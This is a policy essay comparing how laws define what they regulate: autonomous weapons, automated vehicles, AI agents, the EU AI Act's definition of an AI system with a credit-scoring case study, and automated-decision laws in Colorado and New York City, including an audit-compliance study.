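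The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US and Russia opposed such a mandate, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared in the last hours. After twelve years, the parties have agreed on a description of the weapons but have made no new law about them. The description leaves room for later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of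 system, which probably made it easier for states to accept.

### Why driving was easier to grade

Road vehicles show that lawmakers can work with degrees of autonomy. In January 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a scale from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a human could. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions.

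The scale works because everyone agrees that driving consists of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road, so engineers can ask who does each part and who takes over when something fails. The answers also correspond to legal questions. If the driver has to watch the road, a court can blame the driver for looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 draws only one line on this scale. A vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The person in charge of an authorised vehicle is then immune from prosecution for most aspects of how it drives itself.

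An SAE level depends on the role the manufacturer intends the driver to have, rather than on what the system can do, so a manufacturer's stated intent can keep a vehicle outside the rules. Tesla told Californian regulators that its "Full Self-Driving" feature for city streets was a Level 2 system because the driver had to supervise it. The state's permit rules for testing autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, so by Tesla's account they did not apply. India's proposal in Geneva would have let weapons manufacturers avoid regulation in a similar way.

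### Software agents

The Pentagon's directive excludes cyber operations, so a program that breaks into computers does not count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, however independently it works. Officials nevertheless returned to autonomy as a test for software in 2025 and 2026 because of *AI agents*, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent can buy a plane ticket, for example, as well as recommend a flight as a chatbot would.

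Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It described agents by their ability to plan over several steps and take actions towards a goal, while accepting that there was no settled definition. It advised companies to judge an agent's risk by what it can do, including which tools and data it can reach, as well as by how freely it makes decisions. An agent that can read a customer database is less dangerous than one that can also delete it, even if both work without supervision.

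The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on agent security in the same month, and began an initiative on agent standards in February. It described an agent system as a generative AI model together with software that gives the model tools and discretion over how to use them. It asked about agents whose actions can change things outside the system. The UN experts had similarly combined independence with the ability to kill. Autonomy by itself seems to cause little concern, since a program that plays chess against itself, for example, needs no supervision.

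Neither the Singaporean framework nor NIST's work imposes legal duties. The EU's AI Act does, and it can apply to agents even though it does not name them. Its definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which easily includes an agent. An agent sold for screening job applicants falls under the rules for high-risk uses. An agent for general office work is harder to classify, because those rules depend largely on the provider's intended purpose. The developer of the underlying model may also have duties, and when the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it may consider the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

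The Future Society, a think tank, argued in a June 2025 report that the act does cover agents, and that the main difficulty is dividing the work among the companies involved. The model's developer can test for dangerous abilities but does not know which accounts a customer will connect to the agent. The company that builds the agent chooses its tools and how it can be stopped. The customer decides what the agent may do day to day, but often knows least about how it can fail. This reading of the act seems right, but an agent can meet the act's definition and still fall outside its main duties if its provider does not intend it for high-risk use. It is harder to say whether the act would have applied to the agents that broke into outside computers in 2026, partly because some of them were still being tested.

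### A matter of degree

Critics of the autonomy test argue that autonomy is not a fixed property of a machine. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It thought these levels drew attention to the computer when the real issue was how people and computers divided the work, which could change during a single mission. A ship's gun under manual control in port may be on automatic an hour later. A coding agent may ask permission before every command until its user turns the requests off. Turning them off doesn't change the program, but a legal definition based on autonomy might cover it only from then on.

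Defenders of an autonomy test can reply that the law often regulates matters of degree, and that it could regulate very little if it required sharp natural boundaries. Drunkenness is a matter of degree, but legislators still set a blood alcohol limit. Courts decide whether someone is an employee partly by asking how much control the company has over the work.

Autonomy has no equivalent of the breath test for blood alcohol. Driving came close to having one because the task was fixed. Weapons are harder, though an investigator can at least try to determine from records whether a person chose a particular target. A software agent may book travel and then rewrite a company's software, so no single scale will fit it. Regulators could still check settings and logs for narrower facts, such as which actions require approval, whether the agent can spend money and how long it may run before somebody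 looks at the results. But the customer can often change the settings, so a rule based on them would have to bind the customer as well as the developer.

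## AI systems: from a list of techniques to the ability to infer

A program that scores loan applicants has no body, and it has little autonomy if a bank clerk reads each score before deciding, but it can still lead to someone being refused a mortgage. Many lawmakers have therefore chosen a wider category, the AI system, which they define mainly by its ability to turn inputs into outputs that affect the world around it. A payroll program does that too. To exclude ordinary software, drafters can list the techniques that count as AI, such as machine learning, or describe something that AI does and other software does not. The EU tried both while writing the AI Act, and banks still cannot be sure whether the act covers one of their most common scoring methods.

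### Definitions that others copied

The US Congress did not choose between technique and function. Under section 238(g) of the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, which became law in August 2018, AI "includes" five things:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
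- a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans, reasons and acts to achieve goals

A system has to fit only one of these descriptions. A loan-scoring program that learns from past loans fits the one about improving with data. A household thermostat arguably fits the one about unpredictable circumstances, since it adjusts to the weather without supervision.

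The European Commission's expert group on AI published a draft definition in December 2018 and a final one in April 2019. In the definition, people give an AI system a complex goal, and the system perceives its environment by collecting data, interprets the data, reasons about them and decides which action would best achieve the goal. The definition covered both hand-written symbolic rules and numerical models learned from data. Its wording suits a robot or a chess program but is awkward for a credit-scoring program, which only produces a number that the bank then uses to decide what to do.

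In May 2019 the OECD's member governments adopted a shorter definition. They described an AI system as one that runs on a machine and serves "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions, which affect a real or virtual environment. They added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. Credit scoring fits this definition because a credit score is a prediction.

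The OECD text names no technique and does not compare machines with people. Congress borrowed the text's main sentence for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which was meant to give all federal agencies a single definition, as Custis, Walker and colleagues recount in *Lineage Entries*. However, a 2022 law on AI in government and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still refer to the 2018 wording.

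### What researchers call AI

The American text of 2018 was typical of its time in comparing machines with people. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) measured how far policy documents differed from AI researchers on this point. They used a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which separates definitions that compare a machine with a human from those that compare it with an ideal, such as correct reasoning or success at a set task.

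In May 2019, 98 researchers rated whether six technologies relied on AI, without seeing a definition of it. Of these researchers, 93% agreed at least somewhat that Apple's voice assistant Siri did, compared with 80% for automatic number-plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11% for an infrared camera and none for binoculars. Only 18 researchers wrote a definition, and 72% of those definitions described AI by reference to an ideal. In a survey that July, 86 researchers chose among four ready-made definitions, and 65% picked one that referred to an ideal.

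The team then read 40 English-language policy documents from 2017 to 2019. In these documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions, compared with 28% of the researchers' own.

Eighteen original definitions is a small sample, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56%. The July survey is better evidence because it did not depend on anyone classifying free text. The policy documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, so they show how people wrote about AI policy but not necessarily how legislators thought.

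The difference affects whether a law covers tools such as number-plate readers. Members of the same team had earlier found that city employees in Seattle did not regard plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI. An official who looks for human-like machines may therefore leave police surveillance equipment out of a law on AI. Krafft and colleagues feared that human comparisons would draw attention to hypothetical future machines and away from existing ones. That argument is weaker now that many people use chatbots that write much as a person does, though plate readers still do not resemble people. The team recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, partly because the phrase "human-defined objectives" made clear that the goals belonged to people.

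### The OECD changes its text

The OECD removed that phrase in November 2023. The table sets the two texts side by side, with the reasons that the OECD published.

| 2019 | November 2023 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | A system such as ChatGPT acquires some of its objectives in training, without anyone programming them |
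| can "make" predictions and other outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input matters, whether it consists of rules or data |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Generative AI produces text, images and video |
| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
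| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use; the old wording could suggest that one system's autonomy rises and falls |

Specialists disagree about the removal of "human-defined". Christine Custis, who had served on an OECD expert group, points out that developers now use AI models to train other models under written principles, so people may set the objectives only indirectly. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in the same collection that the new text leaves out the people who build AI and gives it a false mystique. The deletion seems right for deciding what a law covers, because a developer could otherwise have argued that nobody had defined a language model's objectives and that the model was therefore not AI. It also does little harm,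 at least in a law that places its duties on named kinds of company.

The word "infers" is harder to defend. According to the OECD, a system infers when it computes an output by passing its input through a model, as when a neural network receives the pixels of a picture and labels the object in it. But many programs compute outputs from inputs, and a programmer can call almost any set of formulas a model.

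Mitchell argues that the word "infer" makes the definition both too broad and too narrow. A traditional weather forecast, which applies the equations of physics to temperature and pressure readings, fits the definition, although few people call it AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which Mitchell counts as AI, did not infer in her sense because it did not use machine learning. She adds that in everyday English only something that thinks can infer, so the word can lead readers to imagine a mind.

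### Annex I and its critics

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, when only the older OECD text existed. It took over the part about human-defined objectives and outputs, and added "content" two years before the OECD did. To qualify as an AI system, however, software also had to use at least one technique from a list in Annex I. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three groups:

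- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists have supplied
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities in the light of evidence), and search and optimisation methods

A list like this is easy to apply because a company's engineers know which techniques they used, but it goes out of date. Article 4 of the proposal therefore let the Commission amend the annex without a new law. However, the amendments had to be based on characteristics similar to those of the techniques already listed, so a very different kind of AI might still have needed a new law.

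Most critics thought the list was too long. It included search and optimisation, which a delivery firm's route planner uses, and statistics, which a pollster's software uses. In comments recorded in a Council file, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland warned that the definition could capture "ordinary automated processes that do not actually involve AI", and that the resulting burden could hamper innovation. Ireland wanted the definition to treat trained models as fundamental to AI.

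The argument for a broad definition is that a decision affects people in the same way whatever method produced it. Suppose a housing association deducts ten points from every applicant who lives in a certain district. The applicant loses the flat whether a manager chose the number, a regression produced it, or a neural network learned something equivalent. A law that covers only the neural network leaves most of the problem unaddressed and gives the association a reason to switch to a cruder method.

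Ireland's worry about the burden is a fairly weak reply, because the act's heaviest duties apply only to listed high-risk uses. A route planner could have counted as an AI system with almost no added burden on its maker. A better reply is that anybody who opens the file can read the ten-point deduction and challenge it under discrimination law, whereas nobody can read a neural network that way. Simple formulas need the act's duties if those duties exist because automated scoring can treat people wrongly on a large scale, but not if they exist because AI is opaque and hard to predict. The act pursues both aims, so neither side could settle the matter by pointing to its purpose.

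The dispute over the definition also matters less than it seemed to in 2021, because the law imposes no duties on most software even when it counts as AI. The definition mainly affects simple programs used in sensitive fields such as hiring, welfare benefits and credit.

### From techniques to inference

Eighteen governments sent written comments on the proposal, and in November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a narrower version. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) still required a system to use a technique listed in the annex, but the system also had to infer how to achieve human-defined objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". The stated aim was to exclude "more traditional software systems". The draft added the word "infer" to the EU's definition two years before the OECD revised its own.

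The Council's common position of December 2022 narrowed the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, as SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reported. It removed the annex, which had listed statistical approaches as a separate group. Two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles, now described the remaining techniques. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) points out that these recitals listed logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The definition therefore still covered a standard statistical method that long predates modern AI.

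By contrast, the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 named no technique in the article and did not require inference. It covered machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and can generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. Members wanted to match the OECD's definition, and they used several phrases that the OECD adopted only five months later. On its face, this was the widest of the EU texts, since almost any program can generate an output for some objective.

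Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, a month after the OECD's revision. The final Article 3(1) closely follows the new OECD text, including the word "infers". However, it still refers to systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", wording that the OECD had just dropped because people could misread it.

The list of techniques partly survives in Recital 12, which explains that the techniques that enable inference include machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, two of the three groups from the 2021 annex. The recital also states that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. So a lawyer deciding whether a program infers will still end up asking which technique its developers used, much as under the Commission's proposal. However, the list is now in a recital, which helps courts interpret the act but has no binding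 force of its own.

The definition relies almost entirely on inference to separate AI from other software. The Commission's draft guidelines, reprinted in *Text of EU Commission Guidelines* (2025), divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. A payroll program can meet most of them, and little besides the word "infers" excludes it. It runs on a machine and arguably has enough autonomy, since the guidelines require only some independence from human involvement and accept systems that need manual input. Its objective is to pay people the right amount, and its outputs change their bank balances. Adaptiveness is optional, because the act provides only that a system "may" have it.

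### Simple systems outside the act

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission approved the draft guidelines four days later. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) place four kinds of simple system outside the definition:

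- *Systems that improve mathematical optimisation.* One example is machine learning that speeds up part of a physics-based weather forecast. Another is software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- *Basic data processing.* This covers databases, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards that summarise figures without recommending anything.
- *Classical heuristics.* A chess program may look several moves ahead and score each position with a formula, without having learned from data.
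- *Simple prediction.* A program may forecast tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

The Commission also interprets "infer" differently from the OECD. It takes the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the building phase, when developers use AI techniques to create the system, whereas the OECD's example concerned the system in use. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails infers in both senses. A program that applies a fixed formula arguably infers in the OECD's sense each time it runs, but not in the Commission's sense if people wrote the whole formula.

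Most of the excluded examples are harmless, and few people would want a sales dashboard to count as AI, but the reasons for excluding them are less convincing. The guidelines count search methods as AI when they are part of a logic-based system, yet they exclude the chess program, which works by searching. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue might not be AI. One paragraph presents early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, and a later one mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how the two kinds differ.

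The exclusion for simple prediction is even stranger. It applies to systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, called performance an "excuse" for placing techniques out of scope. The objection is sound. If a company trained a neural network to predict which job applicants would stay for five years, and the network did no better than a guess based on the average, the guidelines, read literally, would exclude it because it performs poorly. Schuett had found the same fault in definitions that require AI to achieve its goals.

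The Commission also suggests that long-established use could indicate that a system only processes data in a basic way. This criterion is a poor guide to harm, and it is a particular problem for credit scoring, where lenders have relied on the same statistical methods for decades.

### A credit score under each text

The AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but a scoring program has to be an AI system before the list can apply to it. Many lenders use logistic regression. The method gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds the weighted facts together and converts the total into a probability:

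P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the facts, such as income and past late payments, in numerical form. The w's are their weights, and b is a constant. A developer sets the shape of the formula. A computer then uses records of old loans to find the weights that best fit who defaulted and who repaid.

Poretschkin and Naeven used this method to build two scorecards from the same public records of 150,000 borrowers. Both divide each fact about a borrower into ranges and assign points to each range. The estimated odds of repayment double with every 20 extra points.

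For one scorecard, people chose the facts about borrowers and the ranges by hand, with the help of statistics. They split monthly income at 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000. Only the regression weights came directly from the data. For the other scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm searched for the split points that best separated borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. It divided income into eight ranges, with boundaries such as 3,332.5 and 3,920.5. Another automatic procedure selected which facts to keep.

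The two scorecards were almost equally good at ranking borrowers. On a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the manual one scored 0.850 and the semi-automated one 0.852. The points for late payments were also almost identical. A borrower with no recent payments 30 to 59 days late got 8 points on both scorecards, while one with two or more lost 29 points on the manual scorecard and 28 on the other. The gap on the manual scorecard is 37 points, so, other things being equal, the late payer's estimated odds of repayment are about 3.6 times lower (2^(37/20)).

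The paper grades the inference in such systems by how much the data determine. At Level 0, people write the whole rule. At Level 1, data set the numbers in a fixed formula. At Level 2, data also select among options people have listed, such as which facts to include. At Level 3, data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree. At Level 4, as in a neural network, data also shape the features the system uses to describe its inputs. The manual scorecard is at Level 1. The semi-automated one reaches Level 3 because of its ranges, although its final step is also a logistic regression.

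The table adds a points system that a person wrote without fitting it to data. This system would be at Level 0. Some of the table's entries are matters of judgement.

| Text | Points written by a person | Manual scorecard with fitted weights | Semi-automated scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Arguably in, as a knowledge-based approach | In, as a statistical approach | In |
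| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Doubtful; little learning, reasoning or modelling | In; it infers by modelling | In |
| Council position, December 2022 | Doubtful | In; a recital lists logistic regression | In |
| Final act, 2024 | Out; people alone define the rules | Probably in; the weights come from data | In |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Out | Unclear | In, unless its modest performance excludes it |

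Whether the manual scorecard counts as AI becomes doubtful only at the last stage, because of paragraph 42 of the guidelines. That paragraph excludes systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, and it lists linear and logistic regression among those methods. A bank could take this to mean that regression is not AI. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives had repeatedly questioned whether regression was AI.

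Poretschkin and Naeven find the paragraph confusing for good reasons. Regression is not an optimisation method, though a computer uses optimisation to find the weights. The guidelines also state that the excluded models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, whereas recital 12 of the act states that the capacity to infer by its nature goes beyond such processing. They conclude that Level 0 is certainly outside the act and Levels 3 and 4 are inside, and leave Levels 1 and 2 open.

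The better reading is probably that the manual scorecard is AI. The examples that follow paragraph 42, on weather and satellites, concern systems that speed up some other calculation, which a credit score does not do. The guidelines also give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of AI, and a developer can build one with logistic regression. It would be odd to classify the same formula as AI in a spam filter but as basic data processing in a credit score. Still, a bank that treated its scorecard as outside the definition could cite the Commission's own wording.

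If courts accept that opposite reading, a lender could leave the act's scope by changing how it builds its scorecard. Poretschkin and Naeven argue that merging two similar ranges would not be enough, because the structure would still come from the data. Replacing all the algorithm's ranges with hand-drawn ones would remove the capability to infer that came from those ranges, but the lender would also have to choose by hand which facts to score. Its applicants would then lose the act's high-risk protections while receiving nearly the same scores. They might still have rights under the GDPR, whose rule on automated decisions applies regardless of technique.

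## Decisions and services rather than technology

A lender that rewrites its scorecard by hand might escape the AI Act, even though a computer would still be rejecting applicants. Some lawmakers have concluded that the law should be defined by what happens to people, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application, regardless of how the tool was built. The GDPR already works this way. Since May 2018, Article 22, which does not mention AI, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws.

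The word "solely" is hard to apply because most organisations keep a person somewhere in the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants might have had nobody to challenge, because the agency had not refused them and the bank did not know how the score was calculated. A law about automated decisions can avoid defining AI, but it has to specify how much of a decision must be automated for the law to apply.

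### The automated decision system

In April 2019 Democrats in the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies assess their high-risk systems for unfairness and privacy risks. Adams and colleagues link the bill to news stories of the time, including Amazon's admission that one of its algorithms had produced discriminatory results. The bill defined an "automated decision system" as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers". AI appeared in the definition only among the techniques that such a process might use.

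The sponsors' revised bill of February 2022 went further, covering any system, software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The drafters dropped the phrase about facilitating human decisions because it made software sound like a person. They excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, which does not influence the outcome.

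Critics of broad definitions often complain that they would cover a spreadsheet. In the handbook by Adams and colleagues, B Cavello accepts that the bill's definition would, but defends it because a spreadsheet matters a great deal if somebody uses it to make an important decision. The bill limited its reach in other ways, applying only to companies above a certain size and to "critical" decisions in areas such as education, jobs, housing and health care. It also covered the whole procedure around the tool, because a company that automates an already unfair procedure can harm more people more quickly.

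The OECD rewrote its definition after ChatGPT appeared, but the bill's wording has needed no update. The bill's precision is harder to judge, because Congress passed neither bill and no company has had a reason to look for loopholes. One possible loophole is the word "decision", which the 2022 bill leaves undefined. A lawyer could argue that the software only produced a number and that a manager made the decision. The definition also fits AI agents poorly, because an agent can do damage without judging anybody, for example by deleting a customer's files by mistake.

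### The EU's list of uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists the high-risk uses of AI systems in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote identification of people by their faces
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity supply
- education, including admissions and exam marking
- employment, including recruitment, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, including credit scoring, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance
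- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

A separate rule covers AI that is a safety component in products such as lifts. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design their systems so that people can oversee them.

The list in Annex III changed as the EU institutions negotiated it. The Council added life and health insurance. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the negotiators left them out of the final list, though it includes software that marks exams. Other EU rules on platforms apply to those recommender systems.

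The negotiators also added an exemption for systems that work in a listed area without materially influencing decisions, such as a program that only sorts incoming documents into categories. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. Under the act as adopted in 2024, a provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The provider still decides whether the exemption applies, but officials can find out that it has used the exemption and ask to see its reasons.

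### Colorado widens the object and cuts the duties

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of AI systems used for "consequential" decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Most deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's effects.

The act never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it to 30 June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. CFO Dive reports that xAI called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court stopped enforcement on 27 April 2026. Four days later, senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and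 the governor signed it on 14 May. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that somebody uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Its main duties apply if the technology materially influences a consequential decision. A points system that a housing manager wrote by hand can now clearly fall under the law. Under the 2024 act, the manager's lawyer could have argued that the system was not AI because it inferred nothing.

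Colorado's new law covers a wider range of techniques than the 2024 law it replaced, but requires less. It drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive. It also replaces the broad governance framework with requirements for transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Legal services, which were on the 2024 list of consequential decisions, do not appear in the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the new law.

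Applicants keep some rights. A company must tell people when they are dealing with a covered tool, and within 30 days of an adverse decision it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. Applicants can also correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, rights that were largely in the 2024 act. The new law adds rules on how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. It also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such tools, and Holland & Knight (2026) thinks companies should review their AI contracts at once because of this change.

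Legislators could have changed what the law covers without lightening its duties, by keeping the duty to prevent discrimination and applying it to automated decision-making technology. Under the new law, a rejected tenant who suspects discrimination gets an explanation and can sue under existing civil rights law. But a tenant sees only their own rejection, and a bias that lowers a whole group's success rate shows up only in the records of many applicants. The 2024 act would have required the landlord to check for such bias in advance.

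### New York City audits hiring tools

New York City had already written a law that made employers publish such patterns. Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) show why hiring software appeals to employers. The hospital group NYU Langone Health wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, about 29 for each post, and could not process them without data analytics.

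The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) on 10 November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned. The law covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in Inside Privacy). An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

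The audit rests on a simple calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.979. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that needs a closer look. Local Law 144, which the rule implements, sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and fully comply with it, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

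Advocates were already complaining that the council had watered down the original bill, according to VICE's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms*. The department then had to decide what "substantially assist or replace" meant. It revised the definition in December 2022 "to ensure greater focus". Under the final rule, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

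- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

Most speakers at a hearing in January 2023 opposed the narrower wording, according to JD Supra. They argued that a tool would rarely outweigh or overrule the human judgement that goes into any hiring decision. The final rule widened the description of the techniques covered but kept these conditions.

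If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a writing test 30%, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to a third each, the law no longer covers it, although the tool produces the same scores for the same people and the employer will probably hire most of the same applicants. An employer that never writes down its weights has even more freedom in how it describes them.

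Early screening should be harder to exempt. If software ranks a thousand applicants and the recruiter opens only the top fifty files, the employer has rejected the other 950 on the score alone. In the department's example, a tool needs an audit even if it only screens people at an early stage. But the employer decides whether its recruiters rely on the score alone, and nobody outside the company sees the process.

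### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

A Cornell University class helped carry out *Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The employers came mainly from a list of organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and job listings as an applicant might.

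The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City. Only 11 employers overall had published both documents. The count may have missed notices sent by email, because the students did not apply for jobs. Employers of Cornell graduates may also not be typical. Still, a document that a trained student cannot find in half an hour is of little use to applicants.

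An employer with no audit on its website may or may not have broken the law, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of the employers did. An employer might have no such tool. It might have a tool but not know about the law, or be waiting for an auditor. It might have decided that its tool does not substantially assist anybody, or have commissioned an audit and kept an embarrassing result private. The researchers call this "null compliance", a state in which outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

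The compliance rate is the number of employers that comply divided by the number that the law covers, but only the first number can be observed. The 14 audits would mean a rate of about 5% if the law covered all 267 employers with New York jobs, and 100% if it covered only the 14 with audits. Searching websites cannot narrow that range, because the law's coverage depends on how each employer weighs a score internally.

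Employers' answers suggest that many had used this freedom. Consumer Reports emailed the companies for the researchers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not legally an automated employment decision tool. Others announced that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, says the law has a loophole because employers are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role.

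Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but this is little evidence about hiring software in general because employers had good reason to withhold bad results. A federal discrimination case could cost them much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for audits and then not posted them.

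Employers that stop using a tool, or rely on it less, may be doing what the council wanted. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But the law provides no way to tell whether this helped applicants, because nobody audits the human recruiters who take over, and they may be more biased than the software.

### An enforcer with nothing to check

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC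 Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the matter up with the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The difference shows that the department checked carelessly, but its choice of companies matters more. It had taken all 32 from lists of companies with published audits, so its review could catch badly done audits but not employers that had wrongly decided they didn't need an audit.

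The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was true, but the rule made such evidence almost impossible to get without going into companies and asking how they hire. The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to set up a way to find violations other than through complaints, or to study why it received so few. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a separate study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

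Better enforcement would help, but it would not fix the definition. *Null Compliance* recommends defining the covered systems by their purpose, so that the law applies to any tool that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with it. An inspector could check a tool's purpose in the vendor's brochure. This definition would be somewhat too broad, since an employer would have to audit a score even if its recruiters ignore it. That seems a minor drawback, because such an employer can switch the score off. Another option is to require exempt systems to be registered, as the EU does, which would have given New York a list of employers to question.

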